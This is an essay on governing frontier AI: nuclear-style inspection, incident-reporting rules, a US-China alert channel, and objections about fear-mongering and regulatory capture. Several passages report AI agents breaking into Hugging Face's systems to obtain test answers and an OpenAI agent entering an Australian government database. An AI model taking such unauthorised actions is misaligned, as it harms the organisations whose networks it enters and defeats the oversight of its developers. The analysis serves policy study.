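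Government inspectors based at an AI company would see more. The US nuclear regulator, for example, bases at least two inspectors at each power plant. An inspector at an AI developer could read the logs of internal agents, see how staff isolated a test, and ask why a training run had stopped. But a developer's work is mostly digital and changes daily, so the inspector would have to know where to look. Employees who could report problems without losing their jobs would probably find more problems than an inspector would.

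### How far nuclear inspection is a guide

Altman and two colleagues suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. The agency's inspectors start with a state's declaration of its nuclear material. They weigh and measure samples, put seals and cameras on stores, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. They try to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb in time to respond. The agency sets that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

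If 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, the accounts show a shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector could find every file there afterwards. The quantity of plutonium needed for a bomb also depends on physics and has hardly changed in decades, whereas a model's abilities can grow after an inspection, without any change to its weights, if somebody gives it better tools or more tokens.

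Inspecting frontier AI would also be politically difficult. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that have a veto in the Security Council, and they accept nuclear inspections only by voluntary agreement. The IAEA works mainly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. AI inspectors would have to start with the United States and China, two nuclear-weapon states that are used to deciding for themselves what inspectors may see.

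The comparison with nuclear inspection works better for the specialised chips on which companies train models. Few manufacturers make them, and large numbers of them need buildings with enormous power supplies. Inspectors could count them much as the IAEA counts fuel rods. They would learn how much computing power a company had, which is useful for finding an undeclared project, but not whether its latest model could attack a power grid.

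### What counts as an incident, and who has to report it

Tests can cover only dangers that someone anticipated, so governments also want reports of what has gone wrong in practice. They have to decide which events count as incidents.

In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, proposed defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harms covered include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm an AI hazard. In February 2025 it added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, a few of them mandatory, for describing what happened, which system was involved and who was hurt. Governments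 can adopt the framework, but it does not oblige anyone to file a report.

The EU makes reporting mandatory for a narrower set of events. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The law's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so a near miss alone does not count. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, has had its own reporting law since January 2026.

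| | OECD framework | EU law and Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Actual harm; plausible harm counts as a hazard | Serious harm; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Four types of critical safety incident |
| Who reports | Whoever a government chooses | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers |
| To whom | The government that adopts it | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | State Office of Emergency Services |
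| Deadline | None | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| What the public sees | Depends on the government | The authorities must protect confidential information | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |

Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the developer knows, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The first report can be short, but a final report analysing the cause is due within 60 days of the end of the incident.

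How the Hugging Face break-in is classified depends on the wording of each text. It would count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, if the Code covers internal tests. A developer that noticed the attack on its last day, 13 July, would have had until 18 July to report it. But the Commission could not yet enforce the underlying duty, because its powers began three weeks later. In California, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it fitted one of the law's other categories. Under the OECD's definitions, it was at least a hazard and arguably an incident.

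A good system would also collect reports of near misses, because there are usually many more of them than disasters and they reveal the same weaknesses. Companies will hide near misses if every report leads to a fine or bad publicity. The United States addressed this problem in aviation in 1976 by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports. NASA removes the names, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Governments could do the same for AI near misses and reserve penalties for companies that conceal serious harm.

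A shared system should take incident reports from victims as well as developers, and match the victims' reports with the developers' logs. Developers may not know what an agent did on someone else's network, and they may prefer not to ask. Hugging Face could count the intruders' actions from its own records, and Australia's government itself disclosed the access to its health database. If only the victim has reported an event, the regulator has a reason to question the developer.

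Some details are too dangerous to pass on immediately, such as an unrepaired flaw in widely used software that let an agent in. Chinese rules from 2021 already require companies to tell a government ministry about such flaws within 48 hours, and Western officials worry that China's spies read the reports. American and Chinese companies would presumably have similar fears about any system that included the other country's government. The first alert could give only the time, the kind of system affected and what defenders should watch for. A full description, including the method, could follow once the software's maker had repaired the flaw.

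### The agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to exchange some warnings of this kind. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. He left chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Chinese President Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington on 23 September, the day of the Security Council meeting.

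China and the United States published separate lists of results. The seventh item on China's list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers AI. The two sides agree to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

The White House published the American version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost the same. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", because Trump dislikes the term AI. It also describes the dialogue as already established. Washington promises the next exchange "by" November, while China's text has "in" November.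 The change of name probably makes no legal difference, but a later official could read a channel for superintelligence incidents as narrower than one for AI incidents.

Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for an alert or specifies what happens if one side stays silent. The published wording consists of two national summaries, with no common signed document, date of entry into force or procedure for disputes, so it does not look like a treaty. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) called the Chinese statement light on details. The Chinese statement promises a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communication, but the two governments announced no formal document for AI.

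Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi described the commitment more broadly, saying the two leaders would make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

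In remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release. He described the channel as a way for the two countries to alert each other to "serious incidents". The word "serious", which does not appear in the September texts, would exclude many near misses, and one government could decide alone that an event was not serious enough to mention. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would create the channel, which suggests that it was not yet working. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not name who would staff the channel or explain what would follow an alert.

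Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In 2024 Xi and Biden had agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The report does not mention the incident channel, and neither government appears to have announced that it is open. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

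Journalists compared the channel to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments signed a memorandum on the hotline on 20 June 1963, with an annex that specified the equipment and cable routes, and it was working 71 days later. By 5 December 2026, 71 days had also passed since the end of Xi's visit. Connecting two offices is technically much easier now, so the delay in opening the new channel probably comes from deciding who answers and what they may reveal.

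The channel could still be useful in a crude form. If an American company's AI agent turned up in a Chinese power company's network, American officials could quickly call to say it was an accident and tell the operators how to stop it. China would have to decide whether to believe them, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Logs from the developer would make the explanation much more convincing, so the channel needs some agreement on evidence, even without a full definition of an incident.

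How the channel would handle misuse is less clear. In the interview where he announced the military agreement, Bessent also complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. If a criminal downloads an open Chinese model and attacks an American hospital, the developer in China may know nothing about it, so Beijing could not send an alert. Washington might want to alert Beijing and ask for help.

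### Whether incident sharing is the easiest place to start

Friederike Schüür, a senior policy researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, thinks governments should regulate AI nationally wherever they can and the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders. As Stokel-Walker paraphrases her, one task states could realistically take on together is detecting AI incidents and telling each other about them. She proposes this instead of every country building its own surveillance system.

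Good evidence supports her view. All four people who briefed the Security Council asked for incident reporting, and the United States and China accepted a form of it within a week of Bessent's proposal. A government can also warn others about an accident without accepting a limit on its own models. Nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed it, and it took effect in October.

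The precedent is also discouraging in one respect. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. The evidence pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no state has admitted to the release. The stations could at least detect the cloud, whereas an AI agent that enters a foreign network may leave no trace that its victim notices, and the only complete record may be in the developer's logs. Schüür's proposal includes detection, which is by far the harder half.

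Cooperation on testing has also produced more so far. The international network of testing institutes has published a guide and run joint exercises whose results outsiders can read. The US–China channel consists of a sentence in each country's summary of a state visit. But the network does not include China, and its members mostly trust each other already. Among allies, common tests may be as achievable as common incident reports. Between Washington and Beijing, incident alerts are easier than common tests because neither side has to show the other a model.

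Schüür's claim therefore holds better for a small exchange of warnings than for what Bengio and Delangue want, which is reports of all security incidents and full records of what agents did. The United States and China could start with a drill in which one side reports an imaginary escape and the other tries to act on the report. Officials would learn whether the alert reached someone with the authority to respond, and what facts it left out that they would need in a real emergency.

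## The objection that the warnings are fear-mongering

Governments will probably pay for shared tests and incident reports only if they believe the dangers are real. President Donald Trump has called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. Since 2025, his officials have also told other governments that the United States will not accept global governance of AI. Three of their reasons do not depend on whether the warnings are exaggerated. They want nations to govern AI for themselves and the United States to stay ahead of China, and they think delay would deprive people of AI's benefits.

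### Who said what

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States at the Security Council in September 2025. He rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In the United Nations transcript of the debate, he lists "so-called existential risk", social equity and climate catastrophism among the ideological fixations that he says endanger progress. He did warn that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and strengthen systems of political control.

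Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, complained there of a "general atmosphere of fear" at many international meetings and gave the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as an example (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). This was unfair to the Dialogue, which had held only an opening session in New York by then. Many delegates at that session praised AI's potential, according to the Arms Control Association, and the session did not deal with military uses.

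Trump made his strongest statement on 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report, quotes Trump calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissing the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He added that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

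Eight days later, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). Kratsios returned to the Security Council the next day.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Capacity | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | Kratsios, Security Council | National statement | "So-called existential risk" is an ideological fixation |
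| 20 February 2026 | Kratsios, New Delhi | Head of the US delegation | Policy should not focus on "speculative risks" |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump, Truth Social | President, on his own social network | The idea that AI will destroy the world is a hoax |
| 22 September 2026 | Trump, General Assembly | National statement | Critics are like those who warned of global warming, but "we have to be careful" |
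| 23 September 2026 | Kratsios, Security Council | National statement | Worries about control do not justify a pause or new global structures |
| Reported 27 September 2026 | David Sacks | Co-chair of the president's science council | Calls for a slowdown come from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" |

Sacks is a venture capitalist who advises the president, so his remark does not commit the government. "Fearmongering" is the Associated Press's summary of his view, in a report carried by ABC News. Trump's posts matter more because he decides the policy, but diplomats do not have to defend them in a negotiation.

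Kratsios was milder in the Council in September 2026 than a year earlier. In the part of his speech that ABC News quotes, he argued that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's development or constrain it with new global structures, a position that someone who took those worries seriously could also hold. The change may be only in tone, but it makes the official American position easier to defend than the president's posts.

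No other government seems to have called the warnings a hoax at the UN. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration and its allies as "lonely" and contrasts Trump even with Xi Jinping. China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Chinese state media have called proposals for a slowdown a Cold War tactic, but that is an accusation about motives. Russia told the Council in 2025 that a race to develop AI without matching safety efforts could threaten humanity's future, and objected mainly to discussing the subject there.

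The closest support for Trump came from business. Roytburg reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also criticised fear-based accounts of AI when he briefed the Council, but he then called for mandatory disclosure of what agents do.

### Sovereignty

Kratsios argues that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He prefers regulation by sector and by use, under which a medicines regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medicine. In New Delhi he warned governments that some international efforts were purely symbolic and that others would take away their self-determination.

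This is a good argument against a world body that could forbid the training of a model, and the global mechanism that the French foreign minister requested might eventually become one. The argument is weak against agreeing on how to test models, since each government could still decide what to do with the results. Kratsios seems to object to standards that somebody else imposes, since the United States has helped to write the testing guide that its allies use, and he announced an initiative on "industry-led" standards for AI agents in the same speech.

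Sovereignty can also be a reason for cooperation. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, Australia was relying on precautions that an American company had designed. Australia can punish a company that does business there, but only after an intrusion has happened. To prevent another, it needs either the company's goodwill or an agreement with the US government about how developers contain their agents.

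Kratsios, who described AI sovereignty as an occasion for bilateral diplomacy, would probably reply that such an agreement could be bilateral. Only a few countries have frontier developers, so each state would need only a few agreements. But a small state negotiating alone with the United States has little to offer in return and would do better in a group, which is one reason smaller countries like the UN.

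Emmanuel Macron, the French president, means something different by sovereignty. He told the General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power and models and should be able to examine the systems it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Kratsios promises buyers of American AI infrastructure that "it's yours". But a government could own the computers without knowing whether the model running on them might break into a neighbour's network. It would need tests to find out, and most governments could not afford to design their own.

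### Competition with China

Trump told the Assembly that whoever masters AI first wins. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to ABC News. If American companies alone had to slow down, Chinese companies would catch up, and an authoritarian government might end up with the most powerful systems.

The danger is real if a rule binds only one side, but much smaller if it binds both and each can check that the other is complying. The argument therefore supports reciprocity and verification, which is close to what Amodei requested from the Council. American officials may believe that verification will never work with China. That would be a serious objection, but it concerns inspections, and the danger described in the warnings could be entirely real even if the officials were right.

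Russia's 2025 statement contains the best reply to the competition argument. If racing makes people more likely to lose control of AI, winning the race is worth much less, because the winner would be the first to have a system it couldn't control. How much less depends on how likely loss of control is, so this part of the dispute still depends on whether the warnings are exaggerated.

US security agencies accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of trying to illegally distil American frontier models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs, CyberScoop reported. If distillation works well, an American lead is short-lived, and a slowdown could quickly end it. But a faster American developer would also give its rivals better models to copy. Stronger security against copying would help whether or not American developers slow down.

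Trump also thinks the warnings are a hoax meant to help China, according to ABC News. Chinese state media make nearly the opposite accusation, that talk of a slowdown serves American dominance, and the two accusations cannot both be right. When more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures in September, neither the United States nor China joined them. China's absence is hard to explain if the warnings were a Chinese plan.

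### The cost of delay

Delay can do harm. According to Xinhua, Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic had discovered a molecular machine that might be a new gene-editing mechanism with uses in gene therapy. If a rule held up the research behind a treatment by a year, some patients would die waiting. JD Vance, the US vice president, made a broader version of the argument in Paris in 2025, warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative sector", as quoted in SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

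Kratsios compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks the world abandoned out of fear. The comparison has some force, because countries that built fewer reactors often burned more coal, and coal pollution has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have. But accidents, as well as regulators, contributed to that fear. Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 turned many people against nuclear power. American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades after Three Mile Island, although rising costs had already reduced orders. Someone who wants to avoid the same outcome for AI therefore has a reason to prevent an early disaster.

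Kratsios partly accepts this. He said the two main limits on the use of AI in America were uncertainty about regulation and lack of trust, and that policies to protect the public were necessary to earn that trust.

He also called adoption "the critical bottleneck", meaning that people and businesses have been slow to use existing AI. This weakens his case against slowing the development of frontier models. A hospital that has not yet adopted last year's model loses little if next year's arrives three months late. He named lack of finance and technical skills as further barriers for developing countries, but international safety rules cause neither.

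Some developing countries disagree with Kratsios's claim that a focus on safety isolates them from the AI economy. At the 2025 Council debate, Pakistan's defence minister argued that a lack of global standards would widen the digital divide and create new forms of dependency. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked the UN to lead in building a more equitable system of governance. These countries want access to the technology that Kratsios wants to sell them, but they expect better terms under common rules.

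The size of the loss from delay depends on the proposal. Reporting an incident might delay the developer's next test but nothing else. A standard test before release might add weeks, or no time if the developer already runs something similar. The licence that Yoshua Bengio wants developers to obtain before training a model could add months, or more if the licensing office is poorly staffed. Kratsios's objection is a reason to prefer the measures that cause less delay, and to set deadlines for the testers as well as the developers.

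### Incidents, abilities and forecasts

Whether the warnings are exaggerated depends on the warning. Some are about events that have already happened, some about what models can do in tests, and others about what future systems might do.

The incidents are well established. According to Stanciuc, Bengio told the Council that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but that the behaviour was well documented and independent experts had validated it. He added that the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". The UN's Scientific Panel gives the same account, but Bengio co-chairs it. Hugging Face's logs are better evidence, because the company's chief executive distrusts fear-based talk about AI and had no obvious reason to help OpenAI advertise.

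Outsiders know of a handful of intrusions but cannot tell how often agents behave like this, because only the developers know how many test runs produced them. A handful in ten thousand runs would be alarming, while a handful in a billion would mean that the behaviour is very rare. Even a rate of one in a million, however, would produce a thousand intrusions in a billion runs. Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of runs along with each incident.

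The incidents are also weak evidence for the worst fears. The Hugging Face attack lasted five days, and the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. It was a failure to contain and supervise software, and nobody has shown that the agents were trying to escape permanently or that people could not have stopped them. Bengio's statement that the dangers are "real and imminent" is well supported for unauthorised break-ins, but much less well supported for a permanent loss of control.

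Some US officials think the underlying problems are old. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that AI "hasn't created a new set of problems" in finding software flaws and writing code, but had exposed neglected ones, according to CyberScoop. He is right that a human hacker could have exploited the same flaws, and they are worth repairing whoever the attacker is. But no person decided to attack Hugging Face, and repairing the flaws would not explain why the agents did so or show whether their successors will.

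The evidence about what models can do is harder to dismiss as exaggeration. The strongest models of 2026 solve nearly all of the UK AI Security Institute's narrow cyber tests, and common testing errors, such as allowing too few tokens, make models look less dangerous than they are. However, the tests do not measure whether a model would attack anyone without instructions.

Forecasts are the easiest claims to exaggerate because nobody can check them yet. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that AI might overtake most people within five to ten years, but he added that this depended on past trends continuing and that he did not have a crystal ball. He asked governments to plan for several bad outcomes, including loss of control, "even if their probability is small". A year later, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that badly managed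 AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. All three described what might happen, and none of them made the prediction in the Council that Trump's post attacks, that robots will march into cities.

His comparison with climate change has a similar flaw. He told the Assembly that AI's critics were "the very same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. The figure comes from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel, which found that emissions had to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. The panel did not predict that everyone would die. The people are also different, since the main warnings about AI at the Council came from a computer scientist and the heads of AI companies. Altman and Amodei do have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, but that does not prove they exaggerated.

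"Hoax" also implies that the people issuing the warnings know they are false, and Trump has offered no evidence of that. Kratsios's word, "speculative", describes the forecasts much more accurately, but the benefits that he and Trump promise are speculative too. Trump expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and Kratsios expects unprecedented prosperity. Researchers cannot yet guarantee that today's models follow instructions, so it is hard to be confident both that AI will transform the world and that people will always be able to control it.

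A government does not need a precise probability to act on a forecast like Bengio's. If it thinks the chance of disaster is small but not negligible, it can justify precautions that take little effort, such as incident reports, which would be useful even if the disaster never came. The charge of exaggeration has the most force against the most burdensome proposals, such as a long halt to development, which would need much stronger evidence because the losses would be large and certain.

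### Harm that AI already does

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team and is now a fellow at a security research lab at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today. She does not think people worry too much about AI. Her main example is war, and she told the Associated Press that armies already use AI systems "to kill people". According to ABC News, she also thinks a debate about unproven threats is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than one about surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres or the hacking incidents themselves.

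Her complaint fits the Council session fairly well. In the published accounts, none of the four briefers asked for limits on military AI, although they were speaking to the UN body responsible for international peace. Other speakers at the UN that week did raise military AI, including António Guterres, the secretary-general, who warned of "killer robots". ABC News reported that Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, told the General Assembly that AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield.

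The evidence that one concern crowds out another is weaker than it may seem. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. However, it is easier for the public to worry about two issues at once than for the Council to negotiate on both in a single meeting.

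A common testing standard would do little about Shoker's main example, an army that uses AI to choose targets. Tests for misuse measure whether a criminal or terrorist could use a model to do harm, but the army is doing what its government wants. States would need separate rules for military use, such as a requirement for human control over the use of force. Incident reporting could cover both misuse and military use if governments defined an incident to include civilian deaths caused by military AI, though the states with the most advanced armies would almost certainly resist that definition.

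Shoker and the White House both attack talk of extinction, but the White House cannot easily use Shoker's criticism because Shoker wants more scrutiny of AI in military decisions. Kratsios praised that use in the same 2025 speech in which he dismissed existential risk, saying that AI gives "war fighters" better and faster decisions.

### What Washington accepts

The American refusal is narrower than the word "totally" suggests. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Kratsios told the Council in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He did not object to the dialogue itself. The administration also tests models through CAISI, with the developers' consent, and has agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents.

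The United States' main offer to other countries is access to its AI. Kratsios told the Council that Washington wanted its allies and partners to benefit from AI too. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the programmes he announced in New Delhi as a way of empowering allies. Several US agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay for American AI systems. Another programme would integrate local companies' products into those systems, and a new branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers.

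Many governments would welcome this help, which is also a way to sell American technology, but it does not address the safety of what they would be buying. The US government could change that with little effort by giving each buyer the results of CAISI's tests on the models it imports, with the dangerous details removed. This would require no new international body, and a buyer could compare the results with tests from elsewhere if the methods matched.

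A year before he called the warnings a hoax, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system (*Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*, 2025). He also said that AI could be a huge threat without proper attention, according to UNN's *Trump called on all countries to stop developing biological weapons*. The verification proposal was a notable change for the United States, which had rejected a draft protocol for inspections under the convention in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose American companies' secrets.

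Trump did not explain how the system would work. Verification is difficult because laboratories that make vaccines use much of the same equipment as those that make biological weapons. His plan would also use AI to check on states, whereas Amodei asked the Council for ways to check what AI models can do. Both could still be part of one negotiation, since a state that wanted to show it was not developing biological weapons might also have to show that its companies' models refuse to help others develop them. American diplomats could call such an agreement arms control and would not have to accept anything called global governance.

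## The objection that common rules would favour the largest companies

A government can believe that frontier AI is dangerous and still distrust the companies asking for rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the Security Council for common testing standards, although they would have to meet them. Economists explain why a company might want this as regulatory capture, the process by which a regulated industry, or its largest firms, comes to shape rules for its own benefit.

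### The economic theory

The idea comes mainly from "The Theory of Economic Regulation", a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Stigler treated regulation as a product that firms can obtain from politicians in return for votes and money, and that can keep competitors out. This challenged the view that governments regulate only to serve the public. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start up since it was created in 1938. He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

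Politicians may side with companies over their far more numerous customers because each company has more at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and gives five companies $20 million each. No customer will spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists. ProMarket (2021) traces this idea to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organise more successfully than large ones.

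American politics fits the theory only partly. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction, and neither has happened. But the AI industry has avoided federal rules, whereas the airlines in Stigler's example profited from them.

Stigler overstated his conclusion. Another ProMarket essay on his article lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, with that conclusion as the main example. According to Conversable Economist (2022), Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. Large drug companies, for example, can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of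 2010 were meant to make American banks safer, but the cost of complying led many smaller banks to close or sell up. Peltzman's milder version is more useful for AI because it applies even if the danger is real.

### How companies could shape a testing standard

Companies could shape a standard through the experts they supply. Tony Oweke, the former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that AI companies have far more expertise than the governments and international bodies that are supposed to oversee them. The AI commission that the UN's telecommunication agency launched in July has more than 40 founding members, including people from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Even an honest engineer who has spent five years on one company's models will naturally write tests that suit those models.

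Small technical choices can favour one company over another. OpenAI's perplexity measure, for example, would have made Anthropic's models seem closer to a fixed limit than they were, because the two companies divide text differently. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the measure for that reason, but an official without technical training could have accepted it without noticing the effect.

Thresholds are even easier to exploit. Suppose one company's model succeeds in 15% of simulated attacks on a power grid and its rival's model succeeds in 25%. A threshold of 10% would bind both companies, 20% would bind only the rival, and 30% would bind neither. If the first company knows both scores and has a seat on the drafting committee, it has a reason to push for 20%, and it could probably find a credible technical argument for it.

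A large company can also gain from a rule that it had no part in writing, simply because it can afford to comply.

### What a testing duty would cost

If a testing duty cost every developer $20 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of its revenue on the tests. One with annual revenue of $50 million would spend 40%, and would probably have to stop developing the models the duty covers or sell itself to a larger company.

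The simplest remedy is a size threshold. If states exempted developers with revenue below $500 million, the smaller company would pay nothing. But nobody would have to test its model, which could be as dangerous as the larger company's. A small team can now start from a powerful open model, or train its own model on the outputs of a better one, so a developer's revenue is a poor guide to what its model can do. The threshold would also create a sudden jump in costs, from nothing for a developer with revenue of $499 million to about 4% of revenue for one with $501 million.

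Other designs would keep both models within the rule.

| Rule | Cost to developer with $10 billion revenue | Cost to developer with $50 million revenue | Models that get the full tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer pays for its own tests | 0.2% of revenue | 40% of revenue | Both |
| Developers below $500 million are exempt | 0.2% | Nothing | Only the larger developer's |
| A levy on revenue pays for all tests | 0.4% | 0.4% | Both |
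| A $200,000 screening test comes first | 0.2% if full tests follow | 0.4%, or about 40% if full tests follow | Any model that the screening flags |

Under the levy, the larger developer would pay $39.8 million of the $40 million total, and the smaller one about $200,000. The larger company would complain, with some justification, that it was paying to test a competitor's product. Screening is cheaper overall, but a small developer whose model failed the screening would face the full cost unless public money paid for the remaining tests.

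The $20 million figure is only an illustration, and states could influence the real figure. The grid test of 300 long trials would use 9 billion tokens, which would cost $90,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Most of the spending in a large testing programme would go on skilled staff, studies with human volunteers and security. A standard that required only the tests relevant to serious harm would burden small developers much less than one that required a long report on everything.

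### Who makes the charge

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar". On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy", meaning laws in US states such as California, which he said was damaging startups. In September 2026, when he attacked calls for a slowdown, he was co-chair of the president's science advisory council.

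Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, rejected the charge in a statement a week later, Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei said startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company had supported an exemption in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, for developers with revenue below $500 million.

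The exemption is good evidence against the claim about startups, since a company that wanted to crush them would be unlikely to ask for them to be exempt. It is weaker evidence against the general charge, because Anthropic's most serious competitors are well above $500 million and Anthropic could still gain if the tests suited its models better than theirs. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has an interest in the matter, because investors in small AI companies lose money when compliance costs rise.

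Other critics object to the proposal to slow down. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an American opinion piece, accuses companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they can "form a cartel". The concern is reasonable, because competitors who agree to hold back a product normally break the law, and a slowdown could protect today's leading companies from newcomers. It applies much less to a common test, which leaves each company free to build and sell whatever passes.

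According to the published accounts, no state accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture at the Security Council session in September 2026. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report no attack on the companies' motives, even from the United States, whose officials had made such attacks most often. Britain's foreign secretary sided with the companies. Russia's deputy ambassador insisted that dialogue on AI should be between governments, according to 尚 and 谭. That would limit the companies' influence, but he is not reported to have accused them of anything.

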